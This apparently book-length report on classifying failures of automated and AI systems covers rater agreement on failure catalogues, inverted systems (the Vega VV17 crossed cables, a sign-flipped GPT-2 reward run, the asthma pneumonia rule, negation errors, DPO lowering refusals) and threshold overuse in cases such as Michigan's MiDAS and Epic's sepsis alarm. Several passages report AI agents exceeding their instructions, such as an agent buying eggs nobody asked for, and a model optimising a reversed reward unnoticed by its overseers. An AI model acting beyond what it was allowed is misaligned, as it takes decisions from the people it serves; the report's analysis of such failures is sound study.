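Here *p*ₒ is the agreement they observed and *p*ₑ is the agreement they would expect by chance. If each person answers yes half the time, chance alone will make both say yes for 25% of the traces and both say no for another 25%, so *p*ₑ is 0.50 and

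κ = (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88

Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for three people who independently labelled 15 traces with MAST. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Cemri and colleagues also had a language model apply the labels. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which reused MAST on other agents, reports that the model matched the experts 94% of the time with a kappa of 0.77, which implies about 74% agreement by chance. The same 94% can give a much lower kappa when the failure is rare. If two people each say yes to only 5% of traces, they will agree by chance on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, and kappa drops to 0.37.

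Agreement between raters depends heavily on how concrete the definitions are. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters sorted 30 cases into seven categories and agreed on 29, a kappa of 0.957. The researchers attribute this to definitions that refer to observable behaviour. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled 50 traces of agents doing scientific research, and their agreement varied by type of failure. A code file that contradicts the agent's report is easier to classify than shallow thinking, and the researchers are less confident in their results for failures like shallow thinking. Wang and colleagues reported kappas from 0.74 to 0.93 across 139 incidents, depending on the failure mode.

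Automatic labelling makes it practical to label large numbers of traces, but it does not remove disagreement over the labels. *MAESTRO* (2026) compared several language models as judges of failed runs and found that they could disagree on detailed labels even when given the same inputs and definitions.

Some agreement figures deserve little weight. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00, but this is based on 20 incidents rated by the author and one other engineer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives no figure for its 451 records, because a single curator made or settled the initial labels. Even high agreement on a large sample would not show that the labels are useful, since raters would always agree if the only label were "failure".

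### Whether new cases fit

A catalogue should also fit cases its makers did not use to build it. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking a random sample of 280 from the 2,775 incidents their search had left out. They found 23 that belonged in the study, and all 23 fitted the existing 12 modes.

The result is encouraging, with reservations. If the sample is typical, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, roughly a quarter of the total. Finding no exceptions among 23 incidents is also statistically compatible with as many as 12% of the missed incidents needing a new mode. Some modes, such as "Failure goes undetected", are so broad that they could cover many different errors.

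Raji and colleagues' catalogue fit newer technology less well. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) used it as a starting point for classifying 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They had to split "implementation failures" into three modes, one of them hallucination. They also had to add modes for how people use a system, because the original list dealt mainly with faults in the technology. They applied these use-related labels 301 times, including 198 for malicious use, compared with 118 for faults in development and evaluation.

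MAST has similar gaps. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that it concentrates on agents that cooperate, and so overlooks problems that arise between organisations, such as misrepresentation and leaked information. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to use MAST to classify three failures by teams of agents forecasting market outcomes. Two fitted, but no MAST mode cleanly described the third, in which agents seeking consensus settled on a midpoint.

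A catalogue can also list failures that the system being analysed cannot have. *Ask Your Advisor* points out that several MAST modes can occur only if agents communicate. The insurer's single screening system could never show them, so their absence would not mean that it was more reliable than a team of agents.

### Whether a label helps anyone choose a repair

Two labels for the same event can lead to different repairs, and sometimes both are necessary. Li and colleagues labelled cases in which lawyers submitted AI-generated falsehoods to a court as both hallucination, because the system invented the material, and improper use, because the lawyer didn't check it. The first problem requires a better system, and the second requires a rule that lawyers check its output. If the insurer labelled its invented invoice only as a hallucination, it might buy a better language model without installing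 the simple program that compares each citation with the page.

Shekkizhar and colleagues name the layer of the system at which to intervene for each failure mode. But Siva Kumar and colleagues prescribe no technical defences, reasoning that these depend on the situation.

A failure label is a poor guide to what needs fixing if it also fits successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful and failed runs of agents built on three language models. The label "incorrect verification", meaning that the agent had approved something wrong, was common in both.

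| Model | Failed runs with the label | Successful runs with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The label separates failures from successes fairly well for Gemini-3-Flash. For GPT-OSS-120B, half of the successful runs also had the label, so an engineer who saw only the 94% would probably expect too much from fixing verification. *Ask Your Advisor*, like many studies, labelled only failed runs, so its labels don't allow this comparison. The insurer's analysts should therefore label some correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

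### How well the catalogues cover the four kinds

| Kind | Closest entries | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | No entry of its own | Thin |
| Overuse | Excessive agency (Bryan and colleagues), unconfirmed or over-privileged action (*Agent DoG*), boundary violation (Wang and colleagues) | Good for actions nobody asked for, thin for actions taken too often |
| Underuse | Procedural deviation or inaction (*Agent DoG*), premature termination (MAST) | Partial |
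| Wrong output that looks right | Hallucination (Bryan and colleagues, Li and colleagues), failure goes undetected (Wang and colleagues), incorrect verification (MAST) | Good |

The cases behind these catalogues include inversions, but they are classified as other kinds of failure. Raji and colleagues describe a search engine that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do. They classify this as a robustness failure, along with systems that fail when the lighting changes. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that wrote an access check that admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications shipped with the mistake, and the paper uses the case to illustrate failures that go undetected. Both classifications are reasonable, but an analyst who looked for inversion by name in either catalogue would conclude that it never happens.

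The catalogues include many cases of overuse because incidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions are memorable. Wang and colleagues found boundary violations in 261 of their 695 cases, including an agent that bought a dozen eggs when a journalist had asked it only to find cheap ones. The catalogues cover systems that take a permitted action too often much less well. Raji and colleagues give one extreme example, voice-recognition software that marked 97% of English-language tests taken in the UK as suspicious. They class it as a design failure because nobody had designed the system to protect people from false accusations.

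Less extreme error rates rarely reach an incident database. Li and colleagues note that the two repositories they used define an incident as a single event, so harm that builds up gradually seldom appears. An insurer that holds 5% of valid claims when it could hold 2% produces no single event to record. Underuse, such as the 20 fraudulent claims the insurer pays each month, is even harder to observe. Analysts need error rates from their own system to find either problem.

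The catalogues also cover overreliance on these systems more fully than underuse. Bryan and colleagues treat the loss of an organisation's knowledge as a form of overreliance, and Wang and colleagues list unhealthy dependency as a failure mode. Neither catalogue has an entry for an investigator who ignores a reliable file and starts the case from scratch.

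## Inversion: the system does the opposite of what was intended

The published catalogues do not list inversion separately, but an inverted system can do more damage than one that acts at random, because random decisions are sometimes right. Accurate measurements and a good model make an inverted system more likely to produce the wrong result.

### Why a reversed sign is worse than noise

A controller that keeps a vehicle on a painted line might measure the vehicle's drift at each step and steer back by half that distance, so an error of 8 centimetres becomes 4, then 2, then 1. If somebody connects the steering the wrong way round, the controller adds half the error at each step, and 8 becomes 12, then 18, then 27.

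If the controller corrects a share *k* of the error at each step, an initial error *e* becomes *e*(1 − *k*)ⁿ after *n* steps. With the sign of the correction reversed, it becomes *e*(1 + *k*)ⁿ.

A controller that chose its direction by coin toss would do less harm than a reversed one. If the error starts at 8 centimetres and each step removes or adds half of it, the four equally likely errors after two steps are 2, 6, 6 and 18 centimetres, which average 8. A reversed controller increases the error at every step, and a stronger reversed controller increases it faster. A controller that corrects 90% of the error reduces 8 centimetres to 0.8 in one step when it works, but increases it to 15.2 when reversed.

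The insurer's scoring model has no such loop, because it ranks each claim once. The usual measure of a ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, an analyst gradually lowers the suspicion score at which a claim is held and plots the share of fraudulent claims held against the share of valid claims held. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen valid one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has 0.5.

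Reversing the scores puts every correctly ordered pair in the wrong order, so an AUC of *a* becomes 1 − *a*. If the insurer's model has an AUC of 0.95, the reversed version has 0.05. Noise can only pull the AUC towards 0.5, so an AUC far below 0.5 on a large sample means that the model has learned a real pattern and something has reversed it.

### Crossed cables on Vega flight VV17

On 17 November 2020, a Vega rocket took off carrying one Spanish and one French satellite. The first three stages worked normally. The fourth ignited about eight minutes into the flight, and according to SpaceNews, the trouble began immediately. Within 10 seconds, the steering had reached its limit. The stage tumbled with its engine still firing and came down over the Arctic.

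An independent commission found the cause within a month. According to ESA's *Loss of Vega flight VV17* (2020), a misleading assembly procedure had led workers to cross the electrical connections to the actuators that steer the stage, which inverted the steering commands. Each correction would then have increased the deviation it was meant to remove, which is consistent with how quickly the steering reached its limit.

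The design was sound, and the rocket had gone through several checks between the assembly of the stage and final acceptance. The checks missed the fault because of what ESA calls "inconsistencies between specific requirements and prescribed controls", meaning that the prescribed checks did not fully test what the rocket had to do. ESA's announcement doesn't list the checks, but such a gap could hide crossed cables. For example, if the requirement is that a command to steer left turns the stage left, but the prescribed check is only that every actuator has power and moves, a rocket with two crossed cables would pass.

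Giulio Ranzo, head of Vega's main contractor, Avio, told reporters that experienced workers had perhaps made up for imprecise procedures in the past. If so, earlier successes reflected the workers' skill as much as the quality of the procedure. The commission recommended extra inspections and tests for the next two rockets, which Avio had already wholly or partly built. It also recommended permanent changes to assembly and acceptance.

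### Two reversed signs in an OpenAI training run

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. People chose the best of four continuations, and a second model learned to predict their choices. Training then adjusted GPT-2 so that its text scored well with the second model. Left alone, this process can drift into nonsense that happens to score well, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for text that the original GPT-2 would have been unlikely to write. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the formula as

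*R* = *r* − *β* log(*π*/*ρ*)

Here *r* is the predicted human rating, *π* is the probability of the text under the model in training, *ρ* is its probability under the original model, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty.

Somebody rewriting the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. They don't explain how the two flips combined. Their account makes sense if the first flip applied to the whole of *R*, including the penalty, and the second to the penalty alone. The penalty would then have changed sign twice, leaving it correct, and only the rating would have been reversed.

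Some invented scores show the effect. Training favours the text with the highest value in whichever column applies.

| Text | Rating | Penalty | Intended: rating − penalty | Everything reversed: −rating + penalty | Penalty flipped a second time: −rating − penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and fluent | 2 | 1 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| Offensive and fluent | −2 | 1 | −3 | 3 | **1** |
| Gibberish | 0 | 10 | −10 | **10** | −10 |

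Together, the two flips taught the model to write fluent text that human raters would score very low. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. With only one flip, the model would have learned to write gibberish, which anyone would have noticed immediately.

The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had ended. Anyone watching only the value of *R* would have seen it rise, as in a normal run. In a shorter account, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI suggests borrowing Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. With a similar mechanism, any of the people rating the text could have stopped the training.

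### The pneumonia model

An inversion can also come from accurate data and correct code. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program, which produced readable rules, predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

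*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A later account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and see a doctor earlier.

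The rule predicted outcomes well for asthmatic patients who receive intensive care. But it was inverted as a guide to who can safely stay at home, because a hospital that followed it would have withheld the treatment that kept those patients alive.

Measures of accuracy did not reveal the problem. On one dataset, the project's neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data, so rating asthmatics as low-risk would have improved a model's score. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have corrected that, but they could not find out what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. They therefore chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

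Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate type of readable model on records of 14,199 patients. Its AUC of 0.857 was the best of the five methods they compared, but it too treated asthma as protective. The model shows each feature's contribution as a separate graph, so a doctor can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it. Chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. In a less readable model, deleting the asthma column might not be enough, because wheezing, another of the 46 features, could carry the same pattern.

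The insurer could make this mistake too. Suppose it has always sent an inspector to look at cars from one notorious garage, and the visits deter fraud. The records will show little fraud at that garage. A model trained on them will rate the garage's claims as safe, the insurer will stop the visits, and the fraud will return.

### Inversion through a single word

One short word, such as "not", often reverses the meaning of an instruction to a language model. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 105,048 paired questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and tested eight models on it. When a model answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude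 Sonnet 5.

The "not" in an instruction to a robot is harder to dismiss as a slip than the "not" in a strange question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. They gave a robot paired instructions in the same scene, including negated versions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the task without violating the exclusion.

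| Model π0.5 | Positive instructions | Negated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, before the fix | 92.8% | 2.6% |
| Simulation, after the fix | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| Physical robot, before the fix | 91.6% | 12.4% |
| Physical robot, after the fix | 90.8% | 88.8% |

A robot with the same manual skill that chose at random between two objects would succeed about 46% of the time. This robot succeeded 2.6% of the time, which suggests that it usually went for the object it had to avoid. Its training had included only positive instructions. The researchers' fix adds small layers that change how the model represents a negated instruction, and it needs no new robot demonstrations. But it adapts the robot to a chosen set of negated instructions, so the results are weaker evidence about instructions outside that set. Having a second model rewrite each negated instruction as a positive one worked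 less well, with 55.7% success in simulation.

Research on the inner workings of language models suggests that they process "not", but too weakly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong ending. The models preferred the right ending for 92% to 97% of positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of negated ones, which is close to guessing. Yet adding the negation shifted the probabilities in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs. Late in the computation, parts of the model that link related words shifted them back, promoting "bird" because the prompt mentions flying. Disabling those parts in Mistral-7B raised its accuracy on negated prompts from 45% to 66%.

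Yoon and colleagues found a similar weakness. In response to negation, the models they examined suppress the original answer and promote a default substitute of the same type, such as Paris for a capital city. This fails if the support for the original answer is too strong, or if the default is itself the answer to avoid. The models therefore repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it, so a high confidence score does not guard against this failure. Training that demanded a larger correction for more confident answers raised the share of changed answers in one model from 58% to 97% on the questions it was trained for, and from 47% to 85% on five other sets.

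A prohibition can make the forbidden output more likely. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one-word answers while forbidding the obvious word. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when it had been unlikely to use it without the ban, and in 44% when it had been very likely to. In 27% of the failed prompts, the ban made the word more probable, which is inversion in the strict sense. In most of the others, the ban made the word less probable, but not enough to prevent it. These results come from one fairly small model, but they support two simple precautions: describing the wanted output without naming the unwanted one, and using a program to search the output for the forbidden word.

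Speech recognition can lose a negation before any language model processes the text. Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and write the clinical note. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews warns that "do" and "don't" sound alike and that confusing them can completely change the meaning. Her warning is a comment on a study of 11 scribes, not one of its findings, and she gives no error rate. "I do take my blood thinners" and "I don't take my blood thinners" both read naturally in a note, and a doctor who reviews it at the end of the day may not remember which one the patient said.

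### Preference training that raises the opposite answer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way of training a language model on people's choices. Each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This objective allows both probabilities to fall. Suppose a model can give only three answers, and training is meant to make it prefer "No" to "Never".

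| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 60% | 20% |
| Never (rejected) | 30% | 1% |
| Yes | 10% | 79% |

After DPO training to prefer "No" over "Never", the model usually answers "Yes". The training raised the likelihood of "No" from twice that of "Never" to 20 times, which DPO's objective counts as a large improvement because it compares only those two answers.

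*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in real models. The experiments trained on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers, to rule out more complicated explanations. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1% on average, while the probability of "Yes" rose. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

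The inversion happens because a model represents words as lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. Training moves the model along the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer. If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the subtraction removes much of what they share, including the negative meaning, and what remains can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

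Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct better at refusing unsafe requests through preference training, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They then scored each pair of preferred and rejected answers in the training data by how similar the model's internal representations of the two were. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the fall and worked better than the usual remedy of adding ordinary training on the preferred answers.

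Later papers confirm that preferred answers often lose probability, but they differ on the remedy. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) seeks training objectives that resist this drop. *ACPO* (2026) reports the same problem in models that handle images and text, and reduces it by keeping the preferred answer's probability steady while lowering the rejected answer's. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the drop to a few outlying words or word fragments. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct and lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones.

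A fall in the preferred answer's probability is not an inversion in itself, since a harmless synonym may have become more likely instead. An engineer who uses preference training should check which answers have become more likely, as well as whether the gap between the two training answers has widened.

### Testing the direction

The simplest test is to change an input when the correct direction of the output is known. An analyst can take a valid claim, change the date on one invoice so that it contradicts the customer's account, and check that the suspicion score rises. An engineer can command the rocket to turn left and check which way the nozzle moves. For its training run, OpenAI could have scored one pleasant and one offensive sentence and compared the scores.

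Very few cases are enough to expose a complete inversion. The insurer's system catches 90% of fraud, so if its misses are independent, it would pay all three of three known frauds only once in 1,000 attempts, while the inverted version would pay all three every time.

The expected direction of each feature's effect has to come from a source other than the training data. The asthma rule would have passed a test drawn from the hospital records, but a doctor asked to write down whether each of the 46 features should raise or lower the risk would have contradicted it.

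The analyst can test systems that follow written instructions with pairs of inputs that differ only in a negation, a special case of the paired tests used in red-teaming. The insurer might submit the same claim twice under a policy that covers only the customer, once stating "I was driving" and once stating "I was not driving". In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 23 models in a similar way, asking whether they agreed that somebody should, or should not, take a morally difficult action.

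Elkins and Chun found that eight small open models disagreed with about 71% of the statements that somebody should act and 80% of the statements that they should not. They conclude that these models overlook the "not", but a model that tends to disagree with any proposal would produce much the same figures. To distinguish the two explanations, the test needs some pairs with an undisputed answer, including statements with and without a negation that a model should agree with.

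Elkins and Chun also suggest running such a test before each release. They measure the gap between the highest and lowest rates at which a model endorses the same action under different wordings, and propose a limit such as 0.3. Two of their four wordings change more than the negation, so the plain "should" and "should not" pair suits a polarity test better.

Testing the parts separately is not enough to catch an inversion. In the insurer's system, the scoring model and the payment program use opposite conventions for what a score of 100 means, so each passes its own test. Finding the fault requires a test of the whole system, from the document to the resulting payment or hold.

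It also has to run after every change, including repairs. If two programmers notice the mismatch and each reverses the score in their own part, the system will be inverted again. And if two sign errors have been cancelling each other out, correcting only one of them will invert the system.

### What the insurer would notice

If a programmer swaps the commands for "pay" and "hold", the system holds the 9,330 claims it should have paid and pays the 670 it should have held. Two investigators who can check 320 claims a month would notice on the first morning.

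Suppose the ranking is reversed but the system still holds 670 claims a month, because the insurer has set that number to match its budget. The workload and the total number of payments stay the same, and accuracy falls only from 94.9% to 91.3%. The clearest sign is that the investigators stop finding fraud. Normally 27% of held claims are fraudulent, so 15 in a row without fraud would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. At an hour per claim, two investigators could check 15 claims in a day, provided they open the documents.

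An inversion in one subgroup is much harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claims involve bills from abroad, and the ranking is reversed only for these. They have the same rates of fraud and holds as the rest, and we again assume that none of the claims held under the reversed ranking is fraudulent.

| | Working correctly | Reversed for foreign claims only |
|---|---|---|
| Claims held | 670 | 670 |
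| Accuracy | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| Share of held claims that are fraudulent | 27% | 24% |
| Share of all fraud caught | 90% | 81% |
| Share of foreign fraud caught | 90% | 0% |

The first three figures barely change. The fourth changes more, but the insurer cannot calculate it from its own records because it doesn't know which of the claims it paid were fraudulent. The system ranks nine-tenths of claims correctly, which hides the tenth that it ranks backwards. Averages hid a similar contrast in the audit by Elkins and Chun. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a moderate average gap of 0.44, but its gap was 0 in medical scenarios and 1.00, the worst possible value, in financial ones.

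If the investigators counted results for foreign claims separately, they would find no fraud in 67 held claims, where they would normally find 18 fraudulent ones. But someone has to think of separating those claims, and there are many other ways to divide customers. Small groups would also give too little evidence. In a group with 50 claims a month, the system would hold about three, and there would be a 39% chance of finding no fraud among them even if the system were working correctly.

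Claims written for the test avoid this difficulty, because the analyst can write as many as each group needs. They also work better when the records themselves support the inversion, as they did for the asthmatic patients and would for the notorious garage. In those cases, even a separate count for the right subgroup would show no problem until the system had begun to change how people were treated.

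## Overuse and underuse by the system: acting too often or too rarely

A system that ranks cases correctly, rather than backwards like an inverted one, can still act too often or too rarely. Somebody has to choose the threshold, which is the score a case must reach before the system acts, and may set it too low or too high. Lowering the threshold leads to more needless actions and fewer missed ones, and raising it does the reverse.

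### How the threshold trades one error for the other

Suppose the insurer ranks a month's 10,000 claims by suspicion score and later learns which were fraudulent.

| Claims, from most to least suspicious | Fraudulent | Valid | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Next 470 | 60 | 410 | 13% |
| Next 500 | 10 | 490 | 2% |
| Remaining 8,830 | 10 | 8,820 | 0.1% |

With this model, no change to the threshold would reduce both missed frauds and needless holds. The system now holds the first 670 claims, catching 180 frauds, missing 20 and making 490 needless holds. If it held only the first 200, needless holds would fall to 80, but missed frauds would rise to 80. If it held the first 1,170, missed frauds would fall to 10, but needless holds would rise to 980.

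A better model could reduce both errors because it would rank more of the fraud near the top. It might catch the same 180 frauds while holding only 196 valid claims, which is 2% of them instead of 5%. The insurer could then lower the threshold to catch more fraud and still hold fewer valid claims than before. The faulty version is a worse model, since it holds 20% of valid claims and still catches only 90% of the fraud. Its main problem is poor ranking, and raising the threshold would let more fraud through without fixing that.

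### What each mistake costs

The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Write *p* for the probability that a claim is fraudulent, *C*_FP for the cost of holding a valid claim (a false positive) and *C*_FN for the cost of paying a fraudulent one (a false negative). Holding the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP, and paying it has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_FN. Holding is cheaper when

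(1 − *p*) × *C*_FP < *p* × *C*_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

If a needless hold costs £50 and a missed fraud costs £950, the threshold is 50 / 1,000, or 5%. The insurer should, as it does now, hold claims in the groups where 60% and 13% are fraudulent and pay the rest.

These costs rank the versions of the system very differently from accuracy.

| Version | Accuracy | Monthly cost of mistakes |
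|---|---|---|
| Never holds a claim | 98.0% | £190,000 |
| Holds too few | 97.8% | £118,900 |
| As first described | 94.9% | £43,500 |
| Holds too many | 80.2% | £117,000 |

Holding too few claims and holding too many cost almost the same, although their accuracy differs by more than 17 percentage points.

The result depends on whose costs the insurer counts and how large they are. The customer bears most of the £50 by having to wait for the money. An insurer that counted only £10 of its own expenses would set the threshold at 10 / 960, about 1%, and hold the next 500 claims as well. If the typical delay cost a customer £500, perhaps because she needs the car to get to work, the threshold would be 34% and the insurer should hold only the first 200.

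The formula also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. If every investigation costs £30 whatever it finds, the threshold rises to 80 / 1,000, or 8%. The formula also requires real probabilities. A suspicion score of 5 out of 100 means a 5% chance of fraud only if about 5% of the claims with that score turn out to be fraudulent, which the insurer has to check.

Assuming a fixed cost per hold is also a simplification, because once investigators have more claims than they can check, each extra hold lengthens the wait for everyone in the queue.

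### Why most holds can be wrong

Of the 670 claims that the system holds, 27% are fraudulent. With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of fraud caught and *f* for the share of valid claims held, as before, the share of holds that are correct is

*b* × *c* / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This share, which statisticians call precision, depends heavily on the base rate. The table below uses the same model, which catches 90% of fraud and holds 5% of valid claims.

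| Base rate | Fraudulent claims held | Valid claims held | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18 | 499 | 3% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise 67% precision from a trial on a high-fraud portfolio, and the insurer could buy the same model and get 27%.

Low precision alone doesn't prove overuse. With these costs, holding a group of claims is worthwhile if more than 5% of them are fraudulent, and the 27% precision is well above that. But if only 0.2% of all claims were fraudulent, the needless holds would cost £24,950 a month, while the holds on fraudulent claims would save only £17,100.

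The average share of fraud among held claims can also hide overuse among the least suspicious ones. If the system held 1,170 claims, 16% would be fraudulent, well over the 5% threshold. Yet the 500 least suspicious would add £24,500 in the cost of needless holds and save only £9,500. The insurer should therefore compare the threshold with the share of fraud among the least suspicious claims it holds.

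### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched a computer system called MiDAS, which could decide without human review that somebody had committed benefit fraud. According to an early ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS allegedly spread a person's quarterly income evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 and then lost their job halfway through a 13-week quarter would appear to have earned $500 every week, including weeks in which they truthfully reported no income.

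When the records disagreed, the system flagged the person and sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire with a ten-day deadline. Certain answers led automatically to a fraud finding, and so did a failure to reply, according to a 2023 appeals court ruling published by FindLaw. Not replying is weak evidence of fraud, especially because some cases concerned claims from as far back as 2007 and the agency sent many of its decisions to out-of-date addresses.

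The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known 93% figure, from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The table shows that many findings were still wrong even when a person was involved. It doesn't prove that investigators halved the error rate, because the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest.

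In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Asking for repayment might have been justified, but a fraud penalty was not. The system therefore overused fraud penalties when a less severe action was available. An analyst who checked only whether each flagged person had been overpaid would miss this error.

If 15% of the computer's findings were correct, penalising everyone it flagged would make sense only if a missed fraud did at least 5.7 times as much harm as a false accusation (0.85 / 0.15). That is hard to believe when a false accusation could ruin someone. Raji and colleagues describe Brian Russell, a father of two who had to file for bankruptcy and was cleared by the state two years later.

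The agency turned off automatic decisions in August 2015 but kept MiDAS. During the pandemic, the system acted too rarely. On claims under the federal relief law, it could make fraud findings only on a few issues, such as unreported pay, and could not penalise people who had submitted false documents to qualify for the new pandemic benefits. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update*, the tax half of a replacement system is running and the benefits half is due later in 2026.

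### A sepsis alarm with both faults

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals installed an alarm from Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the first version against 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
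|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The alarm missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them. The alarm's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of a random ranking, so changing the threshold would have reduced missed cases or false alarms only by increasing the other. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught. Only 183 of the flagged sepsis patients had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

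Epic had published better figures. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the company defined the onset of sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. Evaluators can count needless and missed actions only after they agree which cases called for action.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that both versions caught 60% of the sepsis cases. Precision was 7% to 14% with the old version and 13% to 26% with the new one. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

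The four sites also illustrate the effect of the base rate.

| Site | Base rate | Share of patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the lowest rate of false alarms, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold, which is why Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the alarm on its own data.

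The 60% figure leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the alarm gives no reliable score for them. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the alarm caught about 42% of the total.

Precision also depends on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a precision of 14.5% per hospital stay but only about 4% per prediction. For a nurse who responds to every alert, the precision is closer to the lower figure. Hospitals can reduce interruptions by silencing repeat alerts for several hours, but Wong and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

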